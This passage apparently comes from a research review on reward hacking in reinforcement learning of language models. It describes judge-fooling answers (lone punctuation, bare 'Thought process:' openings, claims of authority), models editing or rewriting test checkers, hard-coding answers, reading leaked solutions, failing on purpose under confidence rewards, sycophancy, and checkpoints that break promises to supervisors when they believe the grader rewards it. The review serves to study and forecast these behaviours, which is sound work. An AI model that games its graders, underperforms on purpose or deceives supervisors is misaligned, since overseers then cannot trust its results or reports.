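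They also tested rewards that depend on the stated confidence $c$. In one scheme, the reward is $\ln c$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. A policy can approach the maximum reward of zero by giving correct answers with high confidence or wrong answers with low confidence. The second is easier, and both accuracy and stated confidence fell to almost zero. Some models just answered "Unknown".

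A milder scheme pays $1-2(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $-2c^2$ for a wrong one. If the policy has a probability $p$ of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

$$p\big(1-2(1-p)^2\big) - 2(1-p)p^2 = p(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so on hard questions the policy does better by failing on purpose and reporting no confidence. On a set of questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy under this reward was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under the plain correctness reward. With the same confidence-based reward, accuracy barely changed on one mathematics dataset and collapsed on another.

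These results come mainly from the ends of runs. They show that stated confidence can rise or fall depending on what is rewarded. None of these studies reports confidence and accuracy side by side at successive steps of ordinary RLHF, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) still lists tracking how stated confidence develops through post-training as a next step.

### Warmth and agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports how sycophancy changed during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. Two forms increased: giving biased feedback on arguments, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so the reward model cannot have created all of it.

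Sycophancy also depended on the optimisation method. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced how often the answers repeated users' mistakes. The measurements don't include accuracy on ordinary tasks, so they show that sycophancy rose during training but not whether it rose before competence.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* covers more of the pipeline, measuring three open models once after each training stage. One test, which comes close to measuring warm tone, counts how often a model's advice validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The rate was 41% to 53% in base models and 75% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then changed it by at most four percentage points. Base models were therefore already fairly warm, and most of the increase came from imitating example answers,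 before any reward was involved.

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases across the three tests and three models. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% in a final stage that used verifiable rewards, even though such rewards shouldn't favor agreement.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they count changed answers. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts the log-odds by more than its original answer's lead. A claim worth 1.5 units of log-odds overturns an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 2, even if the model gives the claim the same weight both times. Post-training tends to increase the lead, so a model may change fewer answers while deferring to the user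 as much as before.

Yao and colleagues measured the two quantities separately and found that all the base models they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping a correct answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that base models gave up correct answers very often, but its objections escalated to arguments and citations. Two behaviours that are both called sycophancy thus seem to appear at different stages, so a forecast for "sycophancy" would need to specify which one it covers.

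### When short answers pay

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO at Meta to train models that explain whether a post breaks a policy and then give a verdict. When the reward depended only on the verdict, explanations shrank during training from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became practically empty. Measured factual errors also fell, but largely because there were fewer statements to check. The shorter explanations count against the idea that networks take up length simply because it is easy, since answers should then get longer under almost any reward.

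Other experiments hold the model constant and vary another factor, such as the reward. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) started each run from the same Llama model. Its answers grew by a third with GPT-5 as the judge and shrank to half their starting length with rewards the researchers had designed by hand for each task. These figures compare only the start and end of each run.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) tracks answer length during training for one vision-language model and one algorithm. Answers became much shorter when the model trained on one dataset of visual questions, and longer when the training data also included a set of mathematics problems. The paper adds that the loss function can favour a particular length, independently of the reward and the network. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026),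 answers shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO. Rewarding good reasoning steps made them grow out of control until the researchers added a length penalty.

Length trends are just as varied in reasoning runs. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer as the model learned to solve harder problems. By contrast, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers got shorter in its runs with Qwen3 and GLM4 models, whose early answers were sometimes repetitive and hit the token limit. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), the medical search agent's outputs became steadily shorter as its reward rose. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that reasoning ability and length increase together over a whole run, but that math performance tends to improve while length is temporarily falling.

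*T1* (2026) reports that an agent working in a computer terminal took more turns as it solved more tasks, and that both levelled off. The paper cites this as a sign that the extra turns were useful work. Turns can be counted, but that alone doesn't make them a proxy feature.

The direction in which length moves therefore depends on the reward and the data, not on a fixed preference in the network. In some runs, length also changes early. Under the length penalty in *DLER* (2025), the model rapidly shortened its answers early in training and later lengthened them to fill the token budget. *GeometryZero* (2025) reports that length rose rapidly in the first few steps, fell, and then rose again. It attributes the first rise to the model learning to write out its thoughts before answering, and the fall to the model dropping redundant text as it optimised for accuracy. Length may well be among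 the first things to change in many runs, whether it rises or falls. Simplicity could explain that, but so could the large differences in length between the answers a policy samples at the start.

### Competence that was already there

The ordering claim also assumes that the model has yet to acquire competence. Tan and colleagues' mathematics run casts doubt on this. Accuracy rose from 25% to 67% during reinforcement learning, but the model had scored 56% before that training when they asked for its answer in a different format. About three quarters of the apparent gain was an ability the model already had.

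Singhal and colleagues' results with a length-only reward suggest something similar. A reward that only counts tokens can't teach a model facts. If the answers really got better, as the simulated annotators judged, the improvement must have come from information the policy had already learned but had left out of its earlier answers.

Competence can rise quickly. The terminal agent in *T1* solved 49.4% of held-out tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, 56.2% after ten steps and 64.0% at its best, after 110 steps. Nearly half of the improvement came in the first ten steps, which is probably too soon for the agent to have learned much that was new. A proxy such as length might rise before competence when a policy has to learn a skill from scratch, but after it when the policy only has to start using a skill it already has. Few of these studies measured how much of the task their models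 could already do before training.

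## Can the first exploit be named before training starts?

Length, tone and confidence can all shift gradually and at the same time, so it is hard to tell which a policy exploited first. It is easier to tell when a cruder exploit began. For example, a mathematics answer consisting of a single bracket is never correct, and a simple program can detect it. Lyu and colleagues used exploits of this sort to test whether two measurements taken before training could predict which one a policy would use first.

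The two measurements are a pattern's propensity in the starting policy, $\hat p$, and the judge's false-positive rate (FPR), which is how often the judge accepts that pattern as a correct answer. Their product, multiplied by the number of responses $N$ in a training step, is the pattern's exposure, counted here in undeserved rewards per step:

$$x = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Suppose each step has 256 responses. The policy writes one pattern in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1 rewarded responses per step. A second pattern appears in 0.5% of responses, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. Exposure therefore predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern before the second, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

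### Planting the patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems using GRPO, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They tracked 14 families of worthless answers. Some are meaningless, such as stray punctuation or random characters. Many just assert that the answer is correct, in a single word, in another language, inside formatting code or with a claim of authority. Others are written as instructions to the grader, and one family consists of openings like "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Thirteen families come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of automated answer checkers, and the openings come from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025).

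Such answers made up only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 responses, which would give a total exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern had each dose once. A judge's FPR for a pattern doesn't depend on the dose, so this design separates the two parts of exposure.

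Of the 36 main runs, 24 combined four judges, hard and easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine more tested three further judges on hard problems, and three used a policy without planted patterns. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36. Lyu and colleagues also did ten follow-up runs. Six had only two planted patterns, and four had a rule that blocked one pattern. The table shows how many of the first exploits each measure ranked top.

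| Runs | Exposure | FPR alone | Propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs with exploitation | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 two-pattern runs | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 runs with a blocked pattern | 3 | 0 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploit had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity, and only their product, exposure, identified it. FPR alone is better at the easier task of predicting which patterns a policy will exploit at all. When an exploited pattern was compared with an unexploited one from the 24 core runs, the exploited pattern had the higher FPR 93.7% of the time, the higher exposure 97.4% of the time, and the higher propensity 84.7% of the time. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help, since the more accurate judges were exploited slightly more.

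The two-pattern runs address a weakness of the main runs, where planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Here the two patterns together made up only 3% to 3.8%. In four of the runs, one pattern was roughly four to six times as common as the other, and the model always exploited it first, even though the judge accepted the rarer pattern more often. In the other two runs, the judge accepted one pattern three times as often as the other, and the model exploited that pattern first even though it was slightly rarer.

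These are good results for a forecast that Lyu and colleagues recorded before training. However, the 12 main runs share three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. How well FPR predicts the first exploit compared with propensity also depends on the doses. The planted doses differed by a factor of 13 at most, while FPRs ranged from near zero to about 90%. In an ordinary model, one habit could easily be a thousand times as common as another, and propensity alone might then predict the first exploit in most cases.

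Blocking a pattern imitates a developer patching a known flaw. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the first exploit stayed the same. In the other two, they blocked the previous first exploit. The pattern ranked second by exposure replaced it in one run, as forecast. The forecast failed in the other run, where the predicted pattern never became common and the policy first exploited the pattern ranked third by exposure. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary answers, so writing the pattern was hardly better than attempting the problem.

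### Why exploitation needed hard prompts

All exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times. Among the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in difficulty, seven had an exploit only in the run on hard problems, and none had one only in the run on easy problems.

GRPO's advantage formula explains why. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, the mean reward is $q$ and the sample variance is $\tfrac{8}{7}q(1-q)$. The advantage of an accepted response is therefore

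$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. The advantage is 1.87 at $q = 0.2$ and 0.70 at $q = 0.64$, so an accepted exploit counts about 2.7 times as much on a hard problem, where few honest answers earn the reward, as on an easy one.

Rejected exploits widen the difference further. By the same arithmetic, a rejected response has an advantage of −0.47 on the hard problems and −1.25 on the easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time therefore has an average advantage of about 0.94 on hard problems and −0.08 on easy ones. Training would reinforce the pattern on hard problems and slightly suppress it on easy ones, even though its exposure is the same.

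Lyu and colleagues built this into a second score:

$$\hat p\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The numerator multiplied by $\hat p$ is the covariance between the pattern and the reward, so this score is the quantity from the Price equation, measured in standard deviations of the reward. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns 99.3% of the time in the core runs, mostly because it gave low scores to patterns on easy problems that had exposures of up to 9.4 and never took off. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses a related measure called "hack mass", which describes the expected push of an update at a frozen policy, and tests how often its sign at the start predicts a run.

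The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. The gap in advantage remained when Lyu and colleagues looked only at problems from one source, but they didn't repeat the training on those problems alone.

### When an exploit takes hold, and what replaces it

Exposure also gives a rough date for the first exploit. Across the 12 main runs with exploitation, the onset step $t$ followed

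$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log x$$

which is close to $t = 281/x$. The first pattern in the worked example, with an exposure of 3.1, should take hold near step 89. Lyu and colleagues suggest that a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded samples before a pattern takes off, so doubling the rate at which it collects them halves the wait. "Roughly" is doing some work here, since the winning patterns had collected anywhere from 234 to 804 rewards by then.

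In the follow-up runs, all nine correctly predicted exploits began within the forecast window, but the windows are wide. One forecast of step 82 had a window from step 44 to step 153. In the two-pattern runs, exploitation always began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. A simple threshold on top exposure did well at predicting whether any exploitation would occur within 300 steps. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted patterns, 13 had a top exposure of at least 1.92, and exploitation occurred in 12 of those and in none of the other eight.

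The final policy does not always show which pattern was exploited first. In four of the two-pattern runs, the more common pattern was exploited first despite its lower FPR. In three of those four, the other pattern began to spread 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own FPR, so its advantage falls to nearly zero, while a pattern that the judge accepts more often still has a positive advantage. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the other pattern by then, and the first pattern remained dominant.

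### Policies that found exploits by themselves

Lyu and colleagues' policy never found an exploit without planted patterns, but larger policies have. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained against a fine-tuned judge, and after about 450 iterations its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's assessments. It had mostly learned to write single symbols and long strings of gibberish. In a later test, the same judge accepted gibberish only 10.6% of the time, but accepted claims of authority 35.0% of the time. The policy therefore exploited something other than the judge's weakest point, as expected if propensity matters.

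Zhao, Liu and colleagues found a similar collapse when they trained another 7-billion-parameter model against a 72-billion-parameter judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just openings such as "Solution" with no working after them. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. This case is less useful for comparing predictors because FPR and propensity probably both predict such openings. The judge accepted them more often than punctuation. On one set of questions, it accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time and a lone colon 49%. A policy trained to show its reasoning presumably also writes openings often. Testing exposure on either run would require the starting rate of each pattern.

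### Is exposure a measure of simplicity?

Exposure can be read as a measure of simplicity, though Lyu and colleagues do not present it as one. An efficient code describes an event with probability $p$ in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a pattern that the policy writes in 2% of responses takes 5.6 bits, and one that it writes in 0.5% takes 7.6 bits. Adding $-\log_2 \text{FPR}$ to account for the judge brings the totals in the worked example to 6.4 and 7.8 bits. The pattern with the smallest total always has the highest exposure. On this reading, exposure is higher for patterns that have short codes under this particular policy and are acceptable to this particular judge.

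This reading connects the result to description length, but it adds no predictive power because code length under the starting policy is propensity on a logarithmic scale. Code length is also very different from simplicity in the ordinary sense. A lone bracket is one character long, yet all 14 families together have a code length of about 13 bits under the original policy. Raising a pattern's dose from 0.3% to 4.0% reduces its code length by about 3.7 bits without changing any of its characters.

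The experiment provides evidence against a fixed ranking of patterns by simplicity. Three runs against the same judge differed only in the random seed and the doses, but the first exploit was not the same in all three. Any measure based only on the patterns' text would have predicted the same first exploit each time.

One of Lyu and colleagues' checks shows that code length works when it is computed for the whole string, but not when it is averaged per token. They replaced the sampled propensity with the fine-tuned policy's probability of writing each planted string, and the forecasts were as good as before (97.6% on the same test). When they used the average probability per token instead, accuracy fell to 54.3%, barely better than guessing. The average measures how predictable each token is once the string has begun, so short, repetitive text scores well even if the policy would hardly ever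 start writing it.

Lyu and colleagues tested no independent measure of simplicity, and because they set the propensities themselves, their results can't show whether simple exploits tend to have high propensities in an ordinary model. A direct test would compare exploits with equal exposure and check whether a measure like Lovering and colleagues' extractability predicts which comes first. Simplicity could still have an effect after an exploit is discovered, as when Wang and colleagues' policy was slow to master a rigid format.

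*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) comes closer to varying complexity itself. In one experiment, a hint gave away the answer to each mathematics problem, either directly or as a calculation, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. With a direct hint, the policy reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of calculation delayed this further, though the policy eventually reached that level with every version of the hint. Simplicity bias would predict this delay, but so would exposure, because a policy that has to work out the hint probably gets fewer rewards from it at the start.

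Some evidence for that route comes from models that received no further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents playing the word game Wordle could cheat by finding a file that contained the solution. The file was in plain view at the easiest of six levels and encrypted in a maze of folders at the hardest. Cheating became rarer as the file became harder to reach, and two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Complexity may therefore matter largely because it lowers propensity. If so, a developer could skip measuring complexity and count how often the exploit occurs.

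### When hacking takes over a run

Deng and colleagues found that the initial rate of hacking does not determine when hacking takes over, which seems at first to contradict Lyu and colleagues. They trained Qwen3 models on programming problems whose grading had one of two loopholes. In one setting, the policy could write the test function used to grade its code. In the other, code earned full reward if it passed the examples shown in the prompt, so the policy could hard-code those answers. The dataset covers 325 runs and took about 9,000 GPU hours to collect.

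Policies that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach a 50% hack rate. This time could also vary widely for the same starting policy, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. It also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

Their simulator, SimHack, tracks how likely the policy is to solve each training problem, hack it or do neither. At each simulated step, it samples responses to a problem, computes their advantages as GRPO would, and adjusts the probabilities for that problem and others. Deng and colleagues fitted the strength of these adjustments to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then forecast eight training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, using samples from the larger model's starting policy.

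The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, which shows how noisy onset is. One of the eight recipes, with a lower learning rate, had zero error under both methods. Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when hacking never reaches half of the responses, which is probably what happened in those runs. The other seven recipes had an average error of 12.9%, which is still good for a forecast that crosses model sizes.

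Deng and colleagues delayed the onset of hacking by reordering the training problems. The delay averaged 96.6% for four hand-designed orderings, relative to four ordinary ones. The share of honest, correct solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. That fits Lyu and colleagues' finding about hard prompts.

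The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Lyu and colleagues ask which of several exploits comes first within one run, where all the patterns share the same learning rate, problems and policy. Factors that speed up or slow down all the patterns equally can't change their order. Deng and colleagues have one main loophole in each setting and ask when it will dominate under different recipes, so those shared factors matter most. Lyu and colleagues' threshold for onset also comes much earlier in an exploit's growth than Deng and colleagues'. Lyu and colleagues fitted their timing formula to a single recipe, and nothing suggests its constants would carry over to another. CATCH, another study of coding tasks with planted loopholes, supports both studies. As Lyu and colleagues describe it, initial propensity and the difficulty of earning reward both shape when hacking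 emerges.

One result from SimHack is harder to explain by exposure. In the setting with visible examples, ordinary faulty programs that passed the examples were fairly common at first, while clear hard-coding was much rarer. Both earned the full reward, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. A faulty program fits only its own problem, whereas copying the expected outputs works on every problem, so reinforcing it once could make it more common on all of them. That would give a simple, general strategy an advantage that measuring each behaviour's initial frequency would miss. But this result concerns which behaviour eventually dominated, and the faulty programs may still have earned more of the early rewards.

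### Planted words and leaked cheats

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) isolates the effect of propensity. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word per run. It recorded how common the word was before training and when it appeared in half of the stories.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps to reach half |
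|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Each exploit is a single common word, so most measures of simplicity would hardly distinguish them, but the slowest took at least nine times as long as the fastest. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, since even the use of "Tuesday" was still rising at step 100. The starting rates at the bottom of the table are uncertain, as they match only three, two and one occurrences in 640 stories. The times also don't follow Lyu and colleagues' formula, because "midnight" was a fifth as common as "forgotten" but took less than twice as long.

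Prime Intellect also found that very easy tasks can encourage hacking. In a separate experiment, it gave the model a list of writing constraints and secretly rewarded the word "silver". The word appeared in half of all responses after 38 steps when the visible task was almost impossible, 47 when it was trivial and 77 when the model could gradually improve at it. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the exploit replaced the answer, so it could not increase the reward of a policy that already solved the problem. Using "silver" added a bonus to the task score. When every response already meets the constraints, that bonus is the only difference left for GRPO to reinforce. Length and a confident tone are more like "silver" than like the bracket, because an assistant can add them to a correct answer. Easy prompts may therefore offer little protection against them.

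Ordinary fine-tuning data can make a model more prone to an exploit without anyone intending it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle along with the program that checked the solution, so a model could solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning started directly. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were cheats. After this fine-tuning, several models learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to cheat, which suggests that exposure to cheating examples isn't enough for every model.

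In another experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheats from 5% to 20%. The models given 5% were consistently the slowest to start cheating. The examples may also have influenced which cheat a model used. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on them almost always rewrote the checker to approve everything. A 3-billion-parameter model that was not fine-tuned on them changed the target number to match an expression it could compute. Rewriting the checker seems simpler because it requires no arithmetic, but changing one number departs less from an ordinary solution. That may be why the second model found the number change first, though the two models also differ in size.

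### Watching the first checkpoints

Once training starts, a developer has more evidence. In *reward hacking indicators*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI tried to predict exploits from the first few checkpoints. The method gives a model the opening words of reasoning that leads to an exploit and counts how often the model goes on to cheat. It then adjusts the count for how likely the model was to write that opening itself. To get natural-sounding openings, EleutherAI took them from a copy of the model that it had fine-tuned to cheat.

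Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Most of the first real exploits contained no reasoning about cheating and looked like accidents, which the prepared openings could not reproduce. But across 16 cases, the trend in the estimates ranked exploits that later emerged above the others 90% of the time with the earliest cutoff, and every time with a slightly later one. The probability that the model gave to an example exploit ranked them correctly only 50% and 45% of the time, no better than chance. Total probability worked for Lyu and colleagues because each planted pattern was mostly one fixed string. A coding exploit can take many forms, so the probability of one example is a poor guide to their total probability.

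This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. All the exploits that emerged came from a model trained on other exploits, and most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. The training also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. EleutherAI had earlier used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 models on similar problems, as described in *Investigating reward hacking*. Those models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

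EleutherAI also noticed that late exploits were generally more complicated than early ones. One of the first only required a particular phrase in a comment, while a late one involved intercepting the running program to read the expected answer. There were exceptions, such as a late exploit that just needed a validation function that always returned "True". The ordering and prediction claims badly need this kind of evidence about the order of real exploits by complexity, but EleutherAI did not score complexity in advance or compare it with each exploit's starting rate.

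All these forecasts also start from a list of known exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which introduces a family of language models, built such a list by sending agents to attack the training environments before reinforcement learning began. Auditing still continued throughout training, because the policy could find shortcuts that the agents had missed.

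## Which exploits appear only later in training?

Exposure can rank only the exploits that a starting policy already produces occasionally. Some exploits require skills that a model may have to learn during training. For example, a model can't tamper with a test program until it can find and edit one, or make a persuasive case for a wrong answer until it can argue well. Before training, the exposure of such an exploit is practically zero.

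### More capable agents, worse results

The classic evidence involves small agents, not language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation accuracy. For five of the nine rewards, the more capable agents earned less of the true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt.

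In one of the traffic tasks, where a ramp joined a highway, the agent was supposed to shorten commutes but was rewarded for the cars' average speed. Smaller networks helped cars merge, while larger ones learned to hold cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast. Average speed is a very simple proxy, but only the larger networks found the behaviour that exploited it, so ranking proxies by simplicity would not have predicted when the exploit would appear.

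*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem in language models that are now several generations old. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems, were correct. After RLHF, the models convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. Some of the reading answers relied on invented evidence, and some of the wrong programs passed the simple tests that a person in a hurry might try, both of which take more skill than padding an answer.

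Wen and colleagues compared models only before and after training, so their results don't show when the persuasive answers appeared. Most of Pan and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing separately trained agents. More recent studies examine models that use tools, and one follows a large training run through several checkpoints.

### Tampering and skipped steps

By mid-2025, exploits of this kind had appeared in the leading models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts on tasks that could be solved honestly, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. The hard versions of the tasks offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly.

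| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks | Main exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | Reading leaked answers |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | Reading leaked answers, fooling the output checker |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | Skipping steps, tampering |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | Tampering, skipping steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | Skipping steps, tampering |

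The comparison between the two DeepSeek models is the most informative because they share an architecture and pretraining data. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 11.7 to 15.1 percentage points higher in all four task families. V3's exploits mostly involved reading answers left in a file, while R1-Zero more often faked intermediate results or changed the evaluation code.

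We would expect this if reinforcement learning taught a model more skilful exploits, but Thaman calls the comparison observational, since the models differ in their whole post-training. V3's example answers may have discouraged exploits that R1-Zero's training neither encouraged nor discouraged. Capability alone doesn't explain the differences either, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed more of the standard tasks than any other model, with no detected exploits.

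The hard tasks provide some support for simplicity bias, if an exploit's simplicity is measured relative to the honest solution. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12, and all the models in the table exploited more. Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when they are simpler than honest work. The exploits were no simpler than before, so measuring their simplicity alone would not have revealed the change. Harder tasks also make honest attempts fail more often, which was enough to favour exploits in Lyu and colleagues' runs.

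### Learning what the grader wants

Reward-seeking is a more general tendency than any of these exploits. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). A model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about a grader, and a reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

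That makes reward-seeking hard to observe. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI got around this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

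The checkpoints came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The model became more sensitive to the grader over the run. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one did, so the change was not just an increase in dishonesty. The same thing happened on a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report.

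Højmark and colleagues also used harmless conventions, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and tested four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better.

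The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of coding tasks but mixed on the other two. All of this evidence comes from one training run, and fine-tuning a model on invented documents may change more than the intended belief. In that run, reward-seeking grew during training with no clear starting point, since even the early checkpoint sometimes searched for the grader's code.

Learning a specific exploit can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to produce two models that cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. In one evaluation of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for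 the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models had probably learned something broader than the exploit.

### How a rare strategy can win

Suppose a model hardly ever reasons about its reward at the start of training. *Physics of RL*, the toy model mentioned earlier for its idea of "learnability", describes how this habit could still take over. It divides a policy's responses to a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If a share $p$ of responses are reward-seeking and earn $r$ on average, while the rest earn $l$, the expected reward is

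$$p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1, so the toy model writes each one as a sigmoid of an underlying number. Call these numbers $z$ for $p$, $x$ for $r$ and $y$ for $l$. Following the gradient of the expected reward then gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a_z\,p(1-p)(r-l), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = a_x\,p\,r(1-r), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = a_y\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

The first equation is again the covariance rule from the Price equation, under which reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the alternative. In the other two, each kind of response improves faster the more often the policy uses it, and the constants $a_x$ and $a_y$, called learnabilities, set how much it gains from use.

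Suppose a policy is reward-seeking in one response per thousand. Those responses earn an average reward of 0.8, while the others start at 0.2 and improve with training. For simplicity, $a_z$ and $a_y$ are equal, and the reward-seeking responses don't improve while they are rare. While the share of reward-seeking responses, $p$, is small, $1/p$ falls at a rate of $a_z(r-l)$. By the time ordinary responses also earn 0.8, $1/p$ has fallen by only about 3.9, from 1,000 to 996. Reward-seeking therefore stays at about 0.1% of responses, because the model learns to do the task before reward-seeking can become more common.

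Suppose the model trains on many tasks at once. Reasoning about reward on one task raises its probability equally on all the others, but the model has to learn the ordinary skill for each task separately. With $N$ tasks, $1/p$ falls $N$ times as fast. By the time ordinary responses catch up, reward-seeking has reached 0.16% with 100 tasks and about 0.5% with 200. With about 260 tasks, reward-seeking takes over before ordinary responses catch up.

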